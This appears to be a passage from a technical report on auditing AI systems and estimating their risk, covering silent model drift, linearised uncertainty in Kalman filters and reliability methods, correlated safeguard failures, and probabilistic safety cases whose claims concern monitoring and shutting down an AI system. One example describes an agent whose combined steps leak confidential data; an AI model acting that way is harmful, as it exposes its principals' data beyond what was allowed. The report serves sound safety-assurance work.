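An average rate of change can also overstate how many systems change when a few change repeatedly. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked 19,099 entries in a public registry of tools for AI agents for 89 days. On a typical day, about 1.5% of the entries changed. Compounded over 30 days, that rate implies that 36% would change at least once, but only 12% did, because the most active 5% of entries accounted for 61% of the changes. The 37 suspected changes to hosted models were much less concentrated. They affected 29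 of the 189 endpoints, compared with about 34 expected if the changes were spread at random. Bharti's data cover the text of registry entries, not how the tools behave, but tools are part of an agent's surroundings, so an auditor may need to track changes to tools as well as models.

Some changes affect only part of the traffic. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded its Claude models' answers and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An audit before they appeared or after Anthropic fixed them would have missed them.

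A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports such a change in a Claude model, even though Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind its identifier. One component of the model's tendency to favour "yes" or "no" halved while another did not change, a difference that a single summary score could have hidden.

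*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) compared GPT-4.1's decisions over a longer period. In September 2025, the model decided how much to invest in a startup in 5,400 trials that varied the founder's name and university. A year later, Facchini repeated the trials with identical prompts and the same model identifier. The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and was 0.38 in another repeat five weeks later. Taken together, the nine measured effects of name and university changed significantly over the year (p = 0.005), but no single change was significant after the strictest correction for testing nine effects.

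The study cannot show whether OpenAI changed the model itself or only how it runs. The 2025 responses also do not record which model produced them, so that part of the comparison relies on the request code to identify the model.

Facchini also retested five models under unchanged names after five weeks. Only Claude Fable 5.1 showed a clear change, with its preference for elite universities rising from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations. One change among five models gives little information about how often such changes happen, since it is compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference halved from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of the September test. An auditor who compared only two short tests could easily mistake this instability for drift.

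These experiments measure bias in investment decisions, and rare harmful outputs may change at a different rate. The experiments still show that an audit's date matters even when the model's name stays the same.

Advance notice helps only with changes that providers announce. Facchini found that providers promised in their documentation between zero and six months' notice before withdrawing a model. In the two cases where the promise could be compared with the actual notice, the provider had promised six months and gave three. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay stable.

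### Scores across model releases

When a provider openly replaces a model, an auditor at least knows that the old result may no longer apply. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores change in such cases. The study tested three successive releases from each of four families of openly available models, using five sets of questions about truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one release to the next, compared with about 2.2 points expected from sampling noise alone. Of these changes, 47.5% were declines.

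On the two safety tests, the published scores changed by an average of 6.4 points, and 7 of the 16 changes were declines. A newer release is therefore not reliably safer on these tests. The models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and four of the five tests were non-standard versions. The safety tests used yes-or-no questions, so they do not measure how often the models produce harmful text in conversation. Fan and colleagues treat their results as a reason to test each new release, not as an estimate for larger or commercial models.

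Replacing a model can also change the form of a problem. In Facchini's study, the older DeepSeek model gave founders from elite universities substantially more money, while its successor mainly funded them more often. The gap in funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, but the gap in the average amount among funded founders fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. A repeat audit that measured only the average amount would have recorded an improvement.

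Finding no change is weak evidence of stability unless the test could have detected a change that matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test that, when it finds no drift, reports how large a drift it could have missed. In experiments with two small open models, letting a model reason before answering hid most of the drift, so the paper recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

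Audits can miss a very large change in the rate of rare failures. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests before an update and another 3,000 after it, its failure rate could still, under the 3/n rule, have risen from one in a million to almost one in 1,000.

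## When linearised uncertainty propagation overstates safety

An assessor may model the logarithm of a failure rate, for example as a random walk, while the safe bound applies to the rate itself. Linearisation is the quickest way to convert uncertainty about the logarithm into uncertainty about the rate. But the rate grows exponentially with its logarithm, so a straight-line approximation underestimates the probability of a breach, by a factor that can exceed ten million.

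### The first-order rule

Suppose x has mean m and variance v, and the quantity of interest is y = g(x). Near m, a Taylor series gives

g(x) = g(m) + g′(m)(x − m) + ½g″(m)(x − m)² + …

The first-order rule keeps the first two terms, which describe the tangent to the curve at m. Because x − m averages zero, this leaves

mean of y ≈ g(m)

variance of y ≈ g′(m)²·v

Statisticians call linearised propagation the delta method. With several independent inputs, it approximates the variance of the output y by multiplying each input's variance by the square of y's slope with respect to that input, then adding the results. A mean and a variance do not determine the probability of exceeding a limit, so assessors usually also assume that y follows a normal distribution.

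The rule leaves out the curvature of g, which shifts the mean of y by about ½g″(m)v. It also leaves out the skew that arises when g is steeper on one side, which makes a symmetrical spread in x lopsided in y. The most serious loss is in the tail, because a breach depends on the shape of g near the bound, but the rule uses only the slope at the best estimate, which may be far away.

### A worked example

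Suppose an assessor's median estimate of a failure rate is one in 10,000, and the safe bound is one in 1,000. Suppose also that the natural logarithm of the rate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, so there is about a 68% chance that the true rate is within a factor of 4.5 of the median. This uncertainty is small compared with the typical error in Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the worst query.

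The bound is ten times the median, so its natural logarithm lies 2.30, or 1.54 standard deviations, above the mean logarithm. The quantity's logarithm is normally distributed, so the exact breach probability is 6.2%.

The first-order rule works on the scale of the rate itself. At the median, eˣ and its slope both equal 10⁻⁴, so the rate has an estimated mean of 10⁻⁴ and a standard deviation of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The bound appears to be six standard deviations away, and the normal distribution gives a breach probability of about one in a billion.

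| Calculation | Mean rate | Standard deviation | Breach probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2% |
| First-order rule, normal distribution | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0000001% |
| Exact mean and variance, normal distribution | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 22% |

The linearised mean is three times too low because a few possible high failure rates raise the true mean well above the median. Even with the exact mean and variance, a normal distribution gives a breach probability of 22%, more than three times too high, and a 37% chance that the failure rate is negative.

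An assessor who distrusts the normal distribution might use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

P(y ≥ μ + k) ≤ σ²/(σ² + k²)

With the linearised values, k is six standard deviations and the upper limit is 1/37, or 2.7%. This is meant to be a worst case, but it is less than half the true probability because the linearised mean and variance are wrong. The inequality itself is correct, and with the exact mean and variance it gives a limit of 63%, which is valid but too high to be much use.

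### When the error goes the other way

Linearisation can also overstate the risk. Let x be the expected number of incidents in a period. If incidents occur independently, the probability of at least one is y = 1 − e^(−x). Suppose x is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the bound on y is 1. The first-order rule gives y a mean of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.18, so the bound is two standard deviations above the mean and the estimated breach probability is 2.3%. The true probability is zero, because 1 − e^(−x) is always less than 1.

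The direction of the error depends on how the curve bends. A curve that bends upwards never falls below its tangent, so it exceeds an upper limit whenever the tangent does, and sometimes when the tangent does not. Linearisation can therefore understate the risk of exceeding the limit but cannot overstate it. The reverse holds for a curve that bends downwards, because it never rises above its tangent.

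Both statements reverse for a lower limit. Suppose y is the probability that a monitor catches a fault, and it has to stay above 0.2. With the same numbers as before, linearisation gives a 0.9% chance that y is too low, while the true chance is 6.0%.

### How the error persists in a Kalman filter

When a procedure linearises repeatedly, the error from one step can carry into the next, because each step starts from the variance calculated in the previous one.

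The Kalman filter is the standard procedure for tracking a changing quantity. At each step, it predicts the quantity and its variance, then corrects the prediction with a new measurement, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller variance. The formulas are exact for linear relations. The extended Kalman filter applies them to curved relations by drawing a new tangent at each step. *State Estimation* (2026) explains that this filter computes its estimates from the curved model but its uncertainties from the linearised one.

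Suppose an AI product causes x incidents per customer site each month, and the safe bound is 2.5. An auditor can see only the share of sites with at least one incident, which is 1 − e^(−x). The starting estimate of x is 1, with a standard deviation of 1, but the true value is 3. The first audit finds incidents at 95% of sites, with a standard error of 1 percentage point. Solving 1 − e^(−x) = 0.95 gives x ≈ 3.0, with a standard error of about 0.2, which is strong evidence of a breach.

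The extended Kalman filter gives a very different answer. At the starting estimate, the expected share is 63% and the slope of the curve is 0.37. The measured share is 32 percentage points higher, so the filter raises its estimate by about 0.32/0.37, to 1.86. This correction is much too small because the curve flattens as x increases. The filter calculates a standard deviation of only 0.027 for the new estimate, which puts the bound 23 standard deviations above it, although the system is already beyond the bound.

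Further audits barely help. If the second audit also finds incidents at 95% of sites, its result gets only 15% of the weight because the reported variance is small, and the estimate rises to 1.97. After ten identical audits, the estimate is 2.27, with a reported standard deviation of 0.019.

Jiang, Shi and Moura (2024), in *A new framework for nonlinear Kalman filters*, explain why a filter that relies on linearisation can understate its uncertainty. The filter computes the correction that would minimise the variance if the tangent at the predicted value were accurate. This correction moves the estimate to a point where the tangent no longer fits, but the filter still reports the minimum variance. They prove that the reported variance is too small on average if the errors in the approximation average zero. They acknowledge that real errors are less simple and that the reported variance can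 sometimes be too large. The problem gets worse with more precise measurements, because the reported uncertainty shrinks faster than the actual error.

They fix this by drawing a new tangent after each correction and using it to recalculate the variance. If the correction was unhelpful, the filter undoes it. In the example, this method raises the standard deviation after the first audit from 0.027 to 0.58, which gives a 14% chance that x exceeds 2.5. The second audit then has much more influence and moves the estimate to 2.53.

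Repeated linearisation can also make the data appear to contain information that they do not. *T-ESKF* (2025) describes 1,000 simulated runs of a navigation system that combines a camera with motion sensors. These sensors cannot determine absolute heading, but a standard filter treated it as measurable. The filter's heading errors exceeded three times its reported standard deviation.

### Testing whether the reported uncertainty is right

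Engineers check a filter by comparing its errors with the uncertainty it reports. For a single quantity, the test statistic is

(estimate − true value)²/reported variance

It should average 1. A higher average means the filter is overconfident, and a lower one means it is too cautious. In the incident example, the value after the first audit is about 1,750.

Real filters can produce averages of this size. *Probe Sets for Nonlinear Kalman Filtering* (2026) tested filters that estimate a battery's charge and health in simulations. With precise measurements, one published filter had an average between 1,300 and 4,100, so its errors were typically 36 to 64 times larger than it reported. The paper's own filter, which recalculates the variance, stayed between 0.98 and 1.85 across the noise levels tested.

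This test requires the true value, which an auditor of a deployed system does not have. The auditor can instead compare each new measurement with the filter's prediction of it. In the incident example, the filter predicts that the second audit will find incidents at 84% of sites, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. The audit finds them at 95%, which is 9.7 standard deviations higher, so the auditor can see that something is wrong.

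The comparison fails if the filter discards surprising measurements as outliers, which is a common precaution. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the usual test is not valid for the remaining measurements, because the selection makes them look closer to the predictions. In the example, an outlier rule would probably reject the second audit, the evidence that could correct the estimate.

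The two tests can also give conflicting results. In a simulation of drone tracking by radio signals, *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) reports an average of 23.3 on the test against true positions. The correct average was 4, because the filter tracked four quantities, so the reported variance was about six times too small. The test against predicted measurements, however, suggested that the filter overstated its uncertainty. The paper attributes the overconfidence to effects that the two-dimensional filter could not represent. A better treatment of curvature would not have fixed this filter, so a failed consistency test does not prove that linearisation caused the failure.

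When the truth is unknown, a second estimate of the same quantity can help reveal overconfidence. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (2026) tests whether two estimates differ by more than their reported uncertainties allow. If they do, at least one is overconfident, although the test cannot identify which. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the reported uncertainties are accurate, because any error the estimates share cancels out when they are compared.

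### How often 95% ranges contain the truth

Another way to measure overconfidence is to count how often a stated range contains the true value. *Assumed Density Filtering and Smoothing with Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Kuang and Lin, 2025) does this for the Lorenz system, a simplified, chaotic model of atmospheric convection. Kuang and Lin trained a neural network to imitate the system and used several methods to carry uncertainty through the network. The table shows how often each method's 95% regions contained the true state.

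| Task | Linearised | Sigma points | Layer-by-layer formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next state | 5.9% | 50.5% | 98.5% |
| Estimating the current state | 6.1% | 53.5% | 97.9% |
| Estimating past states from all the data | 1.2% | 35.8% | 97.7% |

The sigma-point method passes a few chosen inputs through the full curve instead of using the tangent. Kuang and Lin's own layer-by-layer formula calculates the mean and variance after each layer of the network. The linearised method did worst where it had the most data. Its average error in estimating the current state was larger than that of a constant guess that ignored the measurements.

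Kuang and Lin deliberately chose a hard problem. Their measurements were about one full cycle of the system apart, whereas earlier studies of it used steps at least 100 times shorter. They argue that linearisation tends to work in published applications because researchers choose time steps short enough for it to work. In a second test, where the system was linear and only the measurements were nonlinear, the linearised method's 95% regions contained the true state 74% to 85% of the time. That is far better than 6%, but regions that miss the true state 15% to 26% of the time are still a poor basis for a safety claim.

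In the second test, the recalculation that Jiang and colleagues propose made no difference to the filters' results. On the Lorenz system it helped some filters, but did not bring them close to the accuracy of the layer-by-layer formula.

These results come from physical systems, so the size of the errors may not carry over to estimates of AI failure rates, but proposals for AI systems depend on the same kind of calibration. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for estimating AI risk over time, gives a probability that three kinds of risk all stay within their bounds over future steps. It adds up the probabilities that each risk exceeds its bound at each step while its rating looks acceptable. Over 12 weekly steps there are 36 such probabilities, so a 99% guarantee requires them to average less than 0.03%. If the true values are ten times as high, the guarantee falls to 90%.

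### The first-order reliability method

Structural engineers also use linearisation to estimate very small failure probabilities, but they draw the tangent in a different place. Their first-order reliability method has four steps, which *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) sets out:

1. Convert the uncertain inputs into independent normal quantities with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
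2. Search for the failure point closest to the origin, called the design point.
3. Replace the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs with a flat surface that touches it there.
4. Calculate the failure probability as Φ(−β), where β is the distance from the origin to the design point.

Because a normal distribution is densest near the origin, most of the failure probability usually lies around the design point, which makes it a much better place to linearise than the best estimate. In the failure-rate example, the only input is the logarithm of the rate, and the design point is 1.54 standard deviations from its mean. The method gives the exact answer, 6.2%, whereas linearising at the median gave one in a billion.

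The method needs little computation, and *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) describes it and its second-order extension as perhaps the most important results behind modern engineering design codes. With several inputs, however, the boundary can curve away from the flat surface. If the safe region bulges outwards everywhere, the flat surface cuts off only part of the unsafe region, so the method understates the risk. As an extreme example, suppose a system with ten inputs is unsafe whenever their combined distance from the origin exceeds 3. The method gives a failure probability of 0.13%, but the true figure is 53%, because the boundary surrounds the best estimate on every side. The second-order version corrects for curvature at the design point by fitting a curved surface.

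The boundary may also have more than one nearby failure point. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) gives an example with two design points, at distances of 2.91 and 3.09. Using both gives an estimated failure probability of 0.282%, close to the 0.302% found with 100 million simulations. The estimate falls to 0.18% if the search finds only the nearer point, or 0.10% if it finds only the farther one.

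A search that moves steadily towards lower safety margins can stop at one combination of inputs that leads to a breach and miss the others, or fail to find any. For an AI system, the inputs might include the mix of users, the grader's error rate and the effect of the next update. An assessor who considers only the most obvious combination that leads to a breach would also miss the others.

### Alternatives to linearisation

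The simplest remedy is to convert the bound instead of the uncertainty. In the failure-rate example, taking the logarithm of the bound gives the exact answer. This works whenever the result depends on a single uncertain quantity and always rises or always falls with it. It does not work when the overall failure rate is the sum of uncertain rates from several contexts, because the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms.

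The table applies the more general methods to the failure-rate example, where the true breach probability is 6.2%.

| Method | Breach probability | Cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order rule | 0.0000001% | One slope per input | None |
| Second-order terms | 0.016% | Slopes, and curvatures for every pair of inputs | None |
| Sigma points | 6.7% | About two calculations per input | None |
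| Monte Carlo simulation | 6.2% | About 1,500 calculations for a 10% standard error | Approaches the right answer if the input distribution is right |
| Bounded linearisation error | At most 12.5% | A limit on the error over a whole region | Holds if the limit is correct |
| Worst-case moment bound | At most 63% | A formula here, a large optimisation in general | Holds for every distribution with the stated mean and variance |

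**Second-order terms** add the effect of curvature to the mean and variance. In the example, they raise the estimated mean from 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, but the estimated breach probability is still about 400 times too low.

Sigma points come very close to the right answer here, but only by luck. The calculation uses the median and one point 1.73 standard deviations to each side of it. This gives about half the true standard deviation, an error that happens to offset the one from assuming a normal distribution. If the two outer points are instead one standard deviation from the median, the estimated breach probability is 0.016%. If the bound were one in 100, the original three points would give an estimate of practically zero, when the true value is 0.11%. Cheah and Hu (2024), in *Bounding the Estimation Error Covariance for Nonlinear Systems*, point out that neither second-order terms nor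 sigma points provide a conservative limit on the variance.

**Monte Carlo simulation** draws random inputs, calculates the result for each and counts how many exceed the bound. It needs no assumption about the shape of the curve or the distribution of the result. Smaller probabilities take more samples to estimate. According to *Reliability analysis of high-dimensional models using low-rank tensor approximations* (2016), estimating a probability of about 10⁻ᵏ to within 10% takes more than 10ᵏ⁺² samples, so a breach probability of one in 100,000 needs over ten million. Importance sampling can reduce this number. Each sample only recalculates the formula and requires no new test of the AI system, so even ten million may take a few seconds. Simulation is therefore the natural default for most assessors, although it cannot correct a wrong input distribution.

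**Bounding the linearisation error** keeps the tangent and adds the largest possible gap between it and the curve. For most curves, this gap has no finite limit over all possible inputs. In *Bounding Linearization Errors with Sets of Densities in Approximate Kalman Filtering*, Noack, Klumpp and colleagues therefore consider only a region that contains the true value with a chosen probability. In the failure-rate example, the rate stays below the bound for every input within 1.54 standard deviations of the median. The true value lies in that region with probability 87.5%, so the breach probability is at most 12.5%. This is twice the true figure because the 12.5% includes the probability of very low rates, which also fall outside the region.

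*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to machines that learn by trial and error. The researchers' software predicts the range of states that an action could lead to and blocks the action if the range includes unsafe ones. They found that plain linearisation systematically underestimates this range, and derived a correction from the maximum rate at which the slope can change. In 100,000 simulations of a cart balancing a pole, every outcome fell within the corrected range. They knew the necessary constants for this simulation, but acknowledge that these are often unknown in practice.

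*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) instead measures how far a real system departs from its model and widens the model's range until it covers every recorded run. This gives an upper bound on the probability that a new run falls outside the range, without assuming a particular distribution. The bound requires new runs to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so drift would undermine it.

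**Worst-case moment bounds** extend Cantelli's approach to systems that change over time. Loureiro and Cunis (2026), in *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty*, calculate the highest probability of entering an unsafe region that is consistent with what is known about the starting state. In their simplest example, this limit is 31%, while a simulation using one possible starting distribution gives 7.9%. Only more information about the starting state could justify a limit below 31%. To reach the unsafe region in time, the system has to start above about 0.33. Cantelli's inequality gives the same 31% limit on the probability of starting there, and a specific distribution attains it.

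For an object orbiting near a satellite, the upper limit on the probability was 62% and took 51 seconds to compute. Allowing an error of 0.8% in the starting means and mean squares, which can change one of the variances by almost half, raised the limit to 91%. A region far from the expected path had a limit of 52%, which Loureiro and Cunis think is far above the true probability. The calculation used a second-order approximation of the equations of motion, so the limits are guaranteed only for the approximate orbit and could be wrong for the real one.

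### When linearisation is adequate

Linearisation works well when the curve is nearly straight over the whole range of plausible inputs, including those that would lead to a breach. The table shows how the error grows with uncertainty when the logarithm of a failure rate is normally distributed. In each row the bound is two linearised standard deviations above the median, so linearisation always gives a breach probability of 2.3%.

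| Standard deviation of the log rate | Bound, relative to the median rate | True breach probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.1 times | 2.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 times | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 8.3% |
| 1.0 | 3 times | 14% |
| 1.5 | 4 times | 18% |

An assessor who knows the rate to within about 5% can use the rule for a rough estimate. But if the bound is far out in the tail, the rule is unreliable even when the uncertainty is small. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and a bound 1.6 times the median, the rule gives a breach probability of one in a billion, while the true probability is about 1,300 times higher. The rule performs worst when the uncertainty is large and the breach probability must be very small, as is usually the case for rare harmful outputs.

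An assessor can quickly check the linear approximation by comparing the tangent with the curve two standard deviations above the best estimate, and again at the bound. With a standard deviation of 0.05 in the log rate, the tangent at two standard deviations gives 1.10 times the median and the curve gives 1.105 times. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the tangent gives 4 times the median and the curve gives 20 times, so the assessor should use another method.

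Frequent measurements help filters because the estimate changes little between one linearisation and the next. *Extended Kalman Filter-Based State Estimation for a Nine-Compartment Nonlinear Epidemic Model* (2026) reports a case where linearisation worked. In simulations based on Italy's third wave of COVID-19, a test comparing measurements with the filter's predictions averaged 0.98 for hospital cases and 0.91 for deaths, where 1 means the filter's uncertainty is correct. The average for vaccinations was 0.04, so the filter was far too cautious about them. The paper recommends testing each quantity separately because a combined score can hide which one is wrong.

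Frauenknecht and colleagues also found that plain linearisation can be good enough in practice. A version of their software without the correction still approximated the true range of outcomes well for the cart and pole. Across three simulated tasks, it led to fewer safety violations than an earlier method. This version has no mathematical guarantee, so the evidence for it is its performance on those tasks.

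## Other simplifications in risk estimates for AI systems

Besides linearising, assessors distort risk estimates by multiplying probabilities as if failures were independent and by entering a single value for a quantity they know only roughly. Both shortcuts can make a system look much safer than it is, although in some calculations they make it look less safe.

### Safeguards that fail together

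Suppose a harmful output reaches a user only if three safeguards all fail, and each fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million uses. Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a language that none of them handles well, disables all three 0.1% of the time. Each safeguard still fails 1% of the time overall, but the probability that all three fail is

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

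or about one in a thousand. The shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each safeguard's failures, yet it makes joint failure a thousand times more likely. Separate tests of the three safeguards would give the same results in both cases. An assessor who knows only that each fails 1% of the time can conclude only that they fail together somewhere between 0% and 1% of the time.

A fourth safeguard with the same failure rate barely reduces the risk if the shared cause disables it too. If the shared cause does not affect it, the chance that all four fail falls to about one in 100,000.

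Testers can look for shared causes of failure by running all the safeguards on the same inputs. If the safeguards fail together once in a thousand uses, 3,000 joint tests have a 95% chance of producing at least one joint failure. Confirming a joint failure rate of one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a joint failure, so it is much easier to disprove independence than to support an estimate that assumes it.

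The steps of an agent's task can also depend on one another. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Neither step is a violation alone, but together they may leak confidential data. If the agent takes each step in 1% of its tasks, assuming independence implies that it takes both in 0.01% of them. The true figure could be close to 1% if the same tasks call for both steps. The paper proposes software that estimates the probability of a violation from everything the agent has done so far in the task. This avoids the independence assumption, but the paper presents no experimental results and lists the calibration of these probabilities as an open problem.

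### Probabilities in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to assign a probability to part of one. They used Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method and a published template for arguing that an AI system cannot give dangerous help with cyberattacks.

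The part that Barrett and colleagues chose deals with new kinds of attack, which nobody can test for in advance. Its main claim is that the developer would detect such an attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three claims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within the next five days, and the developer shuts the system down within one more day. Barrett and colleagues give each claim one probability of being true given its evidence, and another that the evidence is sound. They chose the values for illustration.

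| Claim | Probability, given the evidence | Soundness of the evidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Shutdown within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

A seventh probability, 0.8, covers the step from the three claims to the conclusion. Multiplying everything gives

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

Assurance 2.0 also has a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. The seven doubts here add up to 1.5, so the result is −0.5, which counts as zero.

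This lower limit holds however the claims are related, because the chance that at least one claim is false cannexceed the sum of the individual doubts. Barrett and colleagues incorrectly write that it assumes independence. The chance that all seven claims hold also cannot exceed 60%, the lowest of the seven probabilities, so without any assumption about dependence it could be anything from 0% to 60%.

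Under either method, each component needs a probability of about 99.3% for the overall confidence to reach 95%. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult, particularly for claims about the future, such as whether executives would shut down a system at a cost to the company. The fragment is only a small part of the full argument, and a case with 70 components, each at 99.3%, would have an overall confidence of about 60%.

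Multiplying many uncertain claims can, however, give needlessly low confidence. Barrett and colleagues point out that monitoring, revision and shutdown may share a budget and staff, so the claims are not independent. Shared failures increase the risk when one working safeguard is enough, but usually reduce it when every claim has to be true, because the failures overlap instead of occurring on separate occasions. In the earlier example, the chance that all three safeguards work is 97.0% if they are independent and 97.2% with the shared cause. If seven claims at 99.3% were always true or false together, the overall confidence would be 99.3% instead of 95%. A shared budget could have the opposite effect if spending more on monitoring left less for the shutdown procedure.

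The calculation also treats every claim as necessary. If detection took two days and revision took three, the first claim would be false, but the developer could still shut the system down on the sixth day. The product is therefore the probability that every claim holds, which may be well below the probability that the conclusion is true. Each additional uncertain claim lowers the product, so a more thorough safety case can appear weaker. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the result by hand to allow for this, but Barrett and colleagues warn that these adjustments are subjective.

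A better way to raise confidence is to find separate arguments for the same conclusion. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But if half of that 10% comes from an assumption they share, the chance that both are wrong rises to about 5%.

The input probabilities are also hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues tried getting them from a panel of 50 simulated experts, copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different assigned roles. The copies gave estimates, were given a summary of the panel's answers and revised their own, for up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the researchers found the panel better calibrated than the site's human forecasters.

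For the safety case, the panel gave a 71% probability that cyber risks may outpace monitoring and 67% that developers have incentives not to shut a system down. Both figures had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points across ten runs, which measures how repeatable the estimates are, not how accurate. All 50 experts on the panel are the same model, so averaging their answers does not remove the errors they share.

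The calculation can still help a developer decide what to investigate first. In the example, resolving the main doubt about detection raises the overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while resolving the main doubt about shutdown raises it only to 0.20. These comparisons also depend on the assumed inputs, but they can be useful even if the overall figure is not an accurate probability of safety.

### Parameters treated as known

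A calculation can also mislead by treating an estimated parameter as exact. In the earlier example of drift, a random walk that started 1 unit from its bound, with a variance qh of 0.1 before the next audit, had a 0.16% chance of crossing the bound. Suppose the assessor does not know the variance, and qh is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18. Its mean is still 0.1, but the chance of crossing is now

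½ × (almost 0%) + ½ × 1.84% ≈ 0.92%

This is nearly six times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the system drifts faster than expected. Similarly, in the earlier example, the small share of airliner models that were unsafe accounted for almost all of the passenger's risk.

Uncertainty of this size is realistic. The two values of qh differ by a factor of nine, and Zhang and Esposito's 95% confidence interval for the AI interviewer's weekly drift spans a factor of about 19 in the variance.

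Treating the variance as known can also overstate the risk. If the bound is 0.3 units away, which is about a doubling of the failure rate, the chance of crossing is 34% with qh fixed at 0.1 and 26% with the two equally likely values. When uncertainty about the variance is small, fixing the variance understates the risk if the bound is more than about 1.7 standard deviations away and overstates it if the bound is closer. This shortcut is therefore most likely to give false reassurance about systems with wide safety margins.

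An estimate can account for uncertainty about the variance by averaging the crossing probability over all plausible variances, weighted by how likely each one is. In a simulation, this only requires drawing a new variance for each run.

### Errors that pass through a pipeline

Many AI products combine several models, each of which works on the output of the one before. Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues (2024), in *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines*, simulated how errors pass through software that repairs security flaws. A detector looks for vulnerable code, a repair tool tries to fix what the detector finds, and a second detector checks the result. If the first detector finds a share r of the vulnerable samples, known as its recall, and the tool repairs a share f of those, the pipeline as a whole repairs

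f × r

of the vulnerable samples. Quoting f alone as the success rate leaves out every flaw that the detector missed.

After removing outliers, the researchers had 2,328 recall values from 115 publications on AI detectors, ranging from 0.07 to 1.00 with a mean of 0.74. They then allowed for any distribution of recall with that range and mean. In their simulation, a tool that repairs half of what it receives repaired between 3% and 50% of all flaws. This result covers detectors in general, so someone who has measured one detector on their own code can give a much narrower range.

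They also estimate that if every sample is vulnerable at the start, between 50% and 67% remain vulnerable after the same repair process. This result is harder to interpret. Repairing only 3% of the samples would leave 97% vulnerable, so the 67% figure probably does not reflect the worst detector.

Mezzi and colleagues also studied AIBugHunter, a real tool whose creators had evaluated its detector and repair model only separately. They applied the published figures to 879 vulnerable samples. With a recall of 0.86, the detector finds 756 samples and misses 123. The repair model fixes 44% of the samples it receives, or 333, and leaves 423 vulnerable. If the second check has the same recall as the first, it flags 364 of those 423 and passes 59.

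An operator who relied on the final check would therefore believe that 364 samples were still vulnerable, when the true number is 546. The whole pipeline succeeds on 333 of 879 samples, or 38%, compared with 44% for the repair model alone.

When recall is treated as uncertain over the full published range, the simulated success rate runs from 3% to 47%. The upper end slightly exceeds the 44% that a perfect detector would allow, presumably because of random variation in the simulation.

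The model assumes that repairs never break good code and that a failed repair is as easy to detect as the original flaw. Both assumptions favour the pipeline. If failed repairs disguise flaws, the final check will miss more of them.

### CENTRY: risk as a hidden state

*CENTRY*, the 2026 proposal for estimating AI risk over time, treats the risks from a system's data, hardware and model as three hidden states and infers them from the system's observed inputs and outputs. For each state, it carries forward a mean and a covariance (a measure of uncertainty for states with several dimensions), then condenses both into a rating between 0 and 1. The intervention depends on the ratings and might restrict a dataset, reduce computing power or switch to a safer model.

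States with the same rating can differ greatly in risk. The proposal doesn't specify a formula for the rating, but suppose it is the mean plus one standard deviation, and the limit on the risk itself is 0.8. A state with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 and a state with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.3 both have a rating of 0.6. If the distributions are normal, the chance of exceeding the limit is 0.13% for the first state and 4.8% for the second. A policy based only on the rating would choose the same intervention for both.

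In the simplest version of the model, a state with mean m and variance v changes at each step to

new mean = am + b

new variance = a²v + Q

where a is the share of the state that persists, b is a constant shift and Q is the variance of the new random movement. These formulas do not introduce a linearisation error, because they are exact if the state really changes in this way. With a = 1 and b = 0, they describe the random walk used earlier for drift. The paper calls this version an idealisation for complex deployed systems, and its general equation also allows curved relations.

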